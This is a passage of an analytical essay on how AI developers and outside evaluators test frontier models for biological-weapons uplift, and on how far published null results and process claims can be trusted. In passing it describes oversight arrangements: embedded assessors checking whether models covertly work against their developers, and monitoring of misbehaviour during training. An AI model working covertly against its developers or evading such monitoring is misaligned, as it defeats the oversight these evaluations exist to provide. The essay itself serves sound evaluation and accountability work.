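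Anthropic calls these tests early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient" for the skills they concern. A low score would therefore have been good evidence that the model was below the threshold, but a high score does not establish whether the model has reached it. This approach is sensible because predicting how a sequence behaves is only one part of developing a weapon.

Because the model scored high on both tests, the verdict was based mainly on red-teaming and the tabletop exercise. The red-teamers rated how much help the model gave on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower.

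This scale is the closest thing in the card to a condition for changing the verdict, because a 4 corresponds roughly to CB-2, but Anthropic does not explain how many 4s it would take. The chemistry ratings also depended heavily on the individual tester. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the other gave it 0.

According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, there may have been fewer than ten experts in total. If nine experts rated the model and none gave it a 4, up to 28% of similar experts might still have done so (the 95% upper bound from the exact version of the rule of three). A group of attackers would need to include only one such expert.

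The experts' comments support the verdict better than their ratings do. The experts found that the model often proposed the same design however they prompted it, and rarely produced ideas they considered new. It gave figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Its answers also dismissed practical obstacles, and it revised its plans only when challenged. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. This bears directly on CB-2, because a model has not replaced a specialist if it still needs one to correct it.

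The same pattern appeared among a group of Anthropic's STEM fellows, who joined the red-teaming for the first time. The model did much of the design work for them, but Anthropic reports that the resulting plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask useful questions.

The tabletop exercise supports the verdict less strongly. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

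That looks like what CB-2 is meant to detect, although planning on paper how to protect a crop is far easier than making a working weapon, and the specialists were not necessarily among the best in the world. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of the generalists' success came from it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but comparing them with a few teams that had only ordinary internet access would have given better evidence.

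The exercise still has two strengths that other developers could copy. It paired biologists with people who were good at using language models, so no single tester needed both skills. Because the task was to protect a crop, Anthropic could publish the scenario, the time limit and the results with little risk.

Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of the model for most of the human testing, which normally makes a null result more convincing. But it suspects that this snapshot had worse judgement than the final model, and poor judgement was one of its main reasons for the verdict. Anthropic says that the final model had similar weaknesses, and that the problem "modestly" lowers its confidence. STREAM asks developers to estimate the size of such a difference, but the card does not.

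### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released two upgraded products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

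Anthropic decided again that the model did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results of another tabletop exercise. One scenario was about phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was about rare earths. Each had 16 participants, with a limit of 16 hours.

Several of these results support the verdict. No team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best report came from a team of phage experts, which suggests that specialist knowledge still helps. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely related work or treating small variations on existing research as new. The exercise was larger than the one for Mythos 5.1, so the result depends less on a few individuals.

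Other results suggest greater capability. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so by this estimate the model made the work more than seven times as fast. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the phage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Both results are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the model helped substantially.

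The low feasibility scores are the strongest evidence for the verdict, but they have several possible explanations. The model may be unable to produce a workable plan, or two days may be too short for anyone to produce one. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could spend months on the problem. The teams also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A determined group could build better tools, so some of the failures may disappear without any change in the model.

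A positive control would help separate these explanations. Anthropic could give world-leading specialists the same task and the same 16 hours, without telling the graders who wrote each report. If the specialists scored 8 out of 10, the model's score of 3 would be good evidence that it can't replace them. If they also scored 3, the exercise could not have detected a model that had crossed the threshold. None of the results Mowshowitz quotes includes such a comparison.

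Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2. The results look like a modest improvement on earlier models, and such a small step seems unlikely to have taken the model past the threshold. But Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have triggered it. He says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes the final judgement on "vibes", and that this usually leads to good decisions.

Mowshowitz is more doubtful about the future. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses these models share, and is "not convinced" that Anthropic's methods would catch this in advance. It might happen months after a model's release, through a better harness or a new way of working with the model.

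Comparing each model only with the last is also risky, because several modest gains can add up to a large one. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5.1 showed modest gains over Mythos 5. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and gave the same verdict.

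If each of the four releases had a 5% chance of being the first to cross the threshold, the chance that one had done so by November would be about 19%. If there is also a 50% chance that Anthropic's general approach can't detect such a model, four null results are little more informative than one, and they would lower that figure only to about 10%. A reader who considered just the latest step would put the chance below 3%. These rates are invented, but it is easy to overlook the earlier steps when every card describes a modest improvement.

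The August *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous risk report. Verdicts from different months may therefore use different definitions.

An outside test in a different field suggests that the latest step may not have been so small. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and concluded that it was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR did not test biology, and results in novel weapons research can rarely be checked quickly. Still, substantial improvement in another field is a reason to start with a higher estimate of a model's biological skill.

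METR's summary also shows how much an evaluator can disclose in a few lines. It dates the observations to 23 September and says they were based on access through Anthropic's programming interface and some information from the company. It adds that METR received no payment and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Readers can work out from the date that the observations were almost seven weeks old when the model came out.

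### Critics who accept the conclusion

The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agrees with the verdict but criticises the evidence behind it. It argues that this level of testing is probably too shallow for more powerful models, and that Anthropic should recruit more experts. The review and Mowshowitz both relied on what Anthropic had chosen to publish and would have missed anything the red-teamers missed, so their agreement with the verdict should not count as independent confirmation.

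The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic gave the model too small a budget in the RNA test. They put the cost of a million tokens at $50 and the pay of a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The gap could be larger on those figures, because a person who used the full two or three hours would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though this ignores the cost of the model's GPU.

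Money is a crude way to compare a scientist's effort with a computer's, but some evidence supports the reviewers. Anthropic ran a second version of the test with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the standard version had not shown the model's best performance. Because the budget and the earlier reports changed together, readers can't tell which helped. The higher scores probably have little effect on the verdict, since the model had already passed the first warning level and Anthropic based its decision on other evidence.

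The *Review*'s other, more serious complaint about automated tests is that Anthropic had introduced no new ones for CB-2 since 28 May 2026. Mythos 5.1 had passed a warning level on both existing tests, so neither could still support a null result. Every later verdict has had to rely more on experts, who are slow and expensive to recruit.

Mowshowitz had raised a similar concern about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release it under the existing level of protection, but warned that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Both critics think a developer can reach the right verdict by a method that will not stay reliable.

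*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* instead questions whether a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" is useful. Anthropic introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2, so the threshold alone did not determine the company's actions. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. A developer could then disclose that a model now helps design an agent but not produce it, which is more informative than a fourth verdict of "not CB-2".

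### Time, danger and precaution

One answer developers give to such criticism is that there is too little time before a release to run the strongest tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations are limited in time, and says it may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections for two uplift trials and for red-teaming with the US government's CAISI. The biology results for Mythos 5.1 have no such sections, although Anthropic briefly mentions uplift trials in its conclusions.

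Companies have limited time to test models between releases. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, longer than the 48 days between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. But companies set their own release dates, and a shortage of time explains a weak test without making its null result stronger evidence. Reporting how many hours the red-teamers worked takes only a few minutes, even on a short schedule.

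Concern that full disclosure would be dangerous does not explain why Anthropic left out the red-teamers' hours and dates of access. For more sensitive details, Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent party could publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help from a model is hard and prone to error, even for expert researchers with long experience of language models. If so, most attackers will also get less help from the model than it could give. But the people Anthropic recruited to test it face the same difficulty, and one unusually skilled attacker could succeed where they failed.

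Developers can also add safeguards before they are sure that a model needs them. OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT agent* covers a product that can browse the web and use a computer. The company treats the product as High in biology, while acknowledging that it lacks "definitive evidence" of the danger. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 tighter biological safeguards than its weaker models. A mistaken null result then does less harm, because some protection is already in place.

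Anthropic may also disclose less. It says that once the necessary protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for CB-1, where the company already assumes that its leading models have the capability. It would be harder to justify for CB-2, because approved organisations can use Mythos with looser biological safeguards than the public gets, and a thief who copied the model would face no external filters. In both cases, the risk depends heavily on whether the company's judgement about the threshold is correct.

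## Who can vouch for a process statement?

Most of what readers know about a test comes from the company whose model was tested. When Anthropic writes that gaps in a model's knowledge remained despite "persistent effort", readers have to take its word for how hard the testers tried. The company has a reason to make the effort sound large, because a thorough search makes a null result more convincing, and adding a number or a credential to a system card takes almost no work. That isn't evidence that any developer has invented hours or experts. But a careless developer could write much the same sentence as a careful one, so the sentence alone does little to show how careful the testing was.

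### Padding and selection

A developer can inflate a figure without lying. "One hundred hours of expert red-teaming" might include meetings, writing questions, setting up accounts and grading. Suppose testers need 50 hours of questioning on average to find a dangerous capability. The probability of detecting it is 86% if they spent all 100 hours on questioning, but 36% if they spent only 22. A developer can exaggerate expertise just as easily, by listing a famous virologist who spent an afternoon commenting on the plan alongside the people who ran the conversations.

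Selective publication is a worse problem, because every published sentence can be true. If a developer runs five independent exercises on a dangerous model, each with a 50% chance of finding the danger, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find nothing. A developer that wants to publish only a favourable result will therefore nearly always have one. A reader who initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 30% would lower it to 18% after taking that result at face value, but should lower it only to 29% if they know how the developer chose it. If the developer had reported all five exercises and none had found anything, the figure would be about 1%.

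McCaslin and colleagues describe milder forms of selection that already occur. Some model reports give results only for versions with safeguards on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak. In ordinary capability tests, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark, or compared their model with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues think similar habits could spread to safety testing, and point to the harm such habits did in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the tobacco industry funded sympathetic scientists for decades. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

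### What a false statement costs

Those companies were eventually caught, which is the best reply to the charge that developers can say whatever they like about their process. Other people can contradict a specific claim. If a developer says that three virologists spent 240 hours questioning a model, each virologist knows roughly whether that is true, and so do the staff who paid them. A court could ask for the timesheets, and for the unredacted safety documents that California's SB 53 requires developers to keep. But nobody could prove that an effort wasn't "persistent". A precise figure therefore deserves somewhat more trust than an adjective, even if no one has checked either.

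A recent dispute about a different risk shows how such a contradiction can arise. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company considered it more likely too high than too low but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was firmer than the private one, though not false, and the public learned this within three months.

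That happened only because an outsider had seen both versions and was free to discuss the difference. Testers who have signed confidentiality agreements may not be. The deterrent is also too slow for the pace of releases. The Vioxx correction took five years, while Anthropic gave four verdicts on its higher biological threshold between June and November 2026. The deterrent also does little to prevent selective reporting, because testers can't contradict a true account of the exercise they took part in and may not know there were others.

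### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement by a third party that it has seen withheld material and that a claim about it is true. Under STREAM, a developer that shares sensitive details with an independent body instead of publishing them also includes that body's statement in its model report. Developers may do this for any detail they reasonably believe the public shouldn't have, even if the standard doesn't flag it as risky.

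An institute could easily vouch for some process claims. Conversations with an unreleased model usually run on the developer's servers, so the institute could compare the stated hours with the session logs. It could also read the testers' CVs without publishing their names. Neither check would require opening a hazardous transcript. Selective reporting is harder to rule out, because the institute would need a list of every exercise the developer ran, preferably one registered before the developer knew the results.

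Confirming the hours spent on a test helps a reader a good deal if the test was strong and hardly at all if it was weak. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a claimed 100 hours contained only 22 hours of questioning, and that padding is no more likely for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. Suppose the reader also starts with a 30% estimate that the model is dangerous. If finding a danger takes 50 hours on average, a null result lowers that estimate to 11% without an attestation and to about 5% with one. If it takes 200 hours on average, the estimate falls to 23% without an attestation and 21% with one. An attestation that a report is entirely true does not show that the test had much chance of finding anything.

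"Attestation" also covers a weaker arrangement, in which the developer vouches for itself. OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This helps because an evaluator with a few days of access might otherwise publish a reassuring result that the company already knew to be wrong. It also commits OpenAI to a claim that a former employee could later expose as false. But OpenAI has an interest in the result, and "did not contradict" is a weak claim because it would be true even if OpenAI had run no comparable tests.

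METR used an "assurance checklist" in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said METR had redacted details and specific wording from the checklist, along with some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word about the redactions and OpenAI's word about the checklist, and they can't check whether the exact wording of an answer left room for an exception.

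### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

An evaluator can also publish the conditions under which it will work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard for this called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies it in its own biological tests.

If SecureBio thinks it had too little access to judge some aspect of a model, it says so publicly and explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, and it discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have no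 authority to remove an unfavourable finding.

The rule on redactions is the most useful one for readers of a null result. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. To judge what is too dangerous to publish, it checks the material against a set of requests it thinks models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments, rather than leaving the decision to the developer. A gap in one of its reports is therefore less likely to conceal something embarrassing than a gap in a system card.

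SecureBio also guards against developers who train their models to do well on its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It doesn't give developers the answers, and it reports only overall scores so that they can't target individual tasks. These precautions matter most for high scores, and do little to show whether an expert conversation was long or probing enough to support a null result.

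In its practices, SecureBio promises to disclose the tests it ran, the settings, the model configurations and the access window, but readers also need to know how many hours its experts worked and what qualified them, which the practices leave out. SecureBio gave both for GPT-5.5, so its reports can include more than its practices require. The practices are themselves a process statement. SecureBio wrote them about itself and mentions no outside body that checks whether it follows them, although it promises to publish corrections and keep a dated log of changes to the page.

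### METR inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, it would let evaluators see the unpublished material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication.

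The first large test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so in detail, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

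METR's reviewers had weaker rights in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but a report without redactions isn't necessarily better informed, because evaluators with limited access have little to redact.

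METR has also shown that it will disagree with a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of a company's verdict on biological risk would benefit from a similar second opinion, from someone who had read the withheld evidence and was free to say that the company had misjudged whether its models had crossed a threshold.

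No outside reviewer with inside access has yet vouched for a process statement about biology. METR's published reviews of the August risk report cover misaligned behaviour and automated research, and the outside review of Anthropic's biological verdict on Mythos 5.1 was based only on public evidence. SecureBio, which Anthropic lists among its evaluators, would be an obvious choice for biology, but the employee-like access announced in October went to METR.

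Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it is independent, but doesn't answer Gyges's point that Anthropic could withdraw its authority.

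A similar question arises when a developer pays its evaluator. Anthropic has also brought in the consultancy Accenture to evaluate and red-team its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying for this work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

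### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations will evaluate alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays before publication.

| Team at OpenAI | Subject | Main limits on what it can tell the public |
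|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
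| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Redactions and delays; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four is about biology. The safeguards they cover are mostly those that catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use, not those that stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen. OpenAI has long used outside testers for biology, but in a different way. For GPT-5, it had outsiders assess how feasible the model's plans for laboratory work were. Such testers work on an early version of one model and usually can't see whether the company's own tests found something else.

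Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many past test transcripts. OpenAI approves the individuals, provides computing power and workspace, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and will use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

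The restriction on internal models would matter a great deal in biology, because helpful-only models are never released to the public. Under the same terms, an assessor could find a serious capability in such a model and be unable to publish the result. Readers of the system card would then be unaware of a finding that the board's committee knew about.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may explain both how redactions affect its conclusions and how they affect readers' ability to assess those conclusions. The distinction is important for red-teaming because an evaluator can truthfully say that withholding every transcript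 leaves its conclusion unchanged, even when readers have lost the only evidence they could have used to check it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the teams seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Outsiders learn from staff about tests that a company decided not to mention, so the restriction weakens the best available check on what the company chooses to disclose. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees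 that it falls short of Altman's promise.

### Four levels of assurance

With so many kinds of outside check, readers need a way to tell how thorough each one was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far an auditor had to rely on the company's word. These are different from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what testers could do with a model.

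| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
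| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label of this kind would make the phrase "independently reviewed" much more precise. At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm that a described red-teaming exercise took place on a given model version. At AAL-2, the auditor could also ask what other exercises the company had run, which would begin to expose selective reporting. Ruling out deliberate concealment would take AAL-4, which nobody can offer today. METR's October work at Anthropic, which used extensive private data, arguably comes closer to AAL-2 than most earlier evaluations did, but only for the speed of AI research.

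Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding stays valid, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For a biological null result, the conditions might include the model version and the best publicly known elicitation methods. They suggest that an official body oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, and that auditors be paid in new ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for someone else to set the levels, but only a weak reason to reject the idea.

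Readers could not tell from the levels how good the original test was. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that three experts spent 22 hours with a model that kept refusing their questions, and the null result would still deserve hardly any trust.

### Reassurance and information

Sceptics think statements about red-teaming can do more harm than silence, because they sound like evidence and readers may stop asking questions. A large number of hours impresses people who don't know how long a search should take, and the presence of an outside evaluator can have the same effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find. Apollo proposes that developers make definite safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove.

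In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this can work yet. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where companies' claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outsiders have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying, not that they judged difficult questions correctly. If an evaluator publishes only an overall judgement, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator was demanding or friendly.

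This argument is harder to apply to biology, because the most persuasive evidence is often the most dangerous to publish. But evidence about how the search was done is mostly safe to publish, and it already lets outsiders assess the evaluators to some degree. Readers can object that SecureBio's test was too short because SecureBio disclosed its 22 hours of testing, the dates and its trouble with refusals, rather than only its conclusion. Similarly, critics who think Anthropic used too few experts on Mythos 5.1 counted the dots on a chart that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

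Partial disclosure is more useful than a bare verdict for readers who allow for what a developer might have padded or left out. It can mislead readers who don't, like the one who accepted a single favourable exercise out of five and arrived at 18% instead of 29%. Developers could remove much of that risk by adding one sentence to each system card, stating how many exercises they ran on the model and whether the card describes all of them. They could then hide an exercise only by making a false statement, which a former employee or an embedded assessor could expose.
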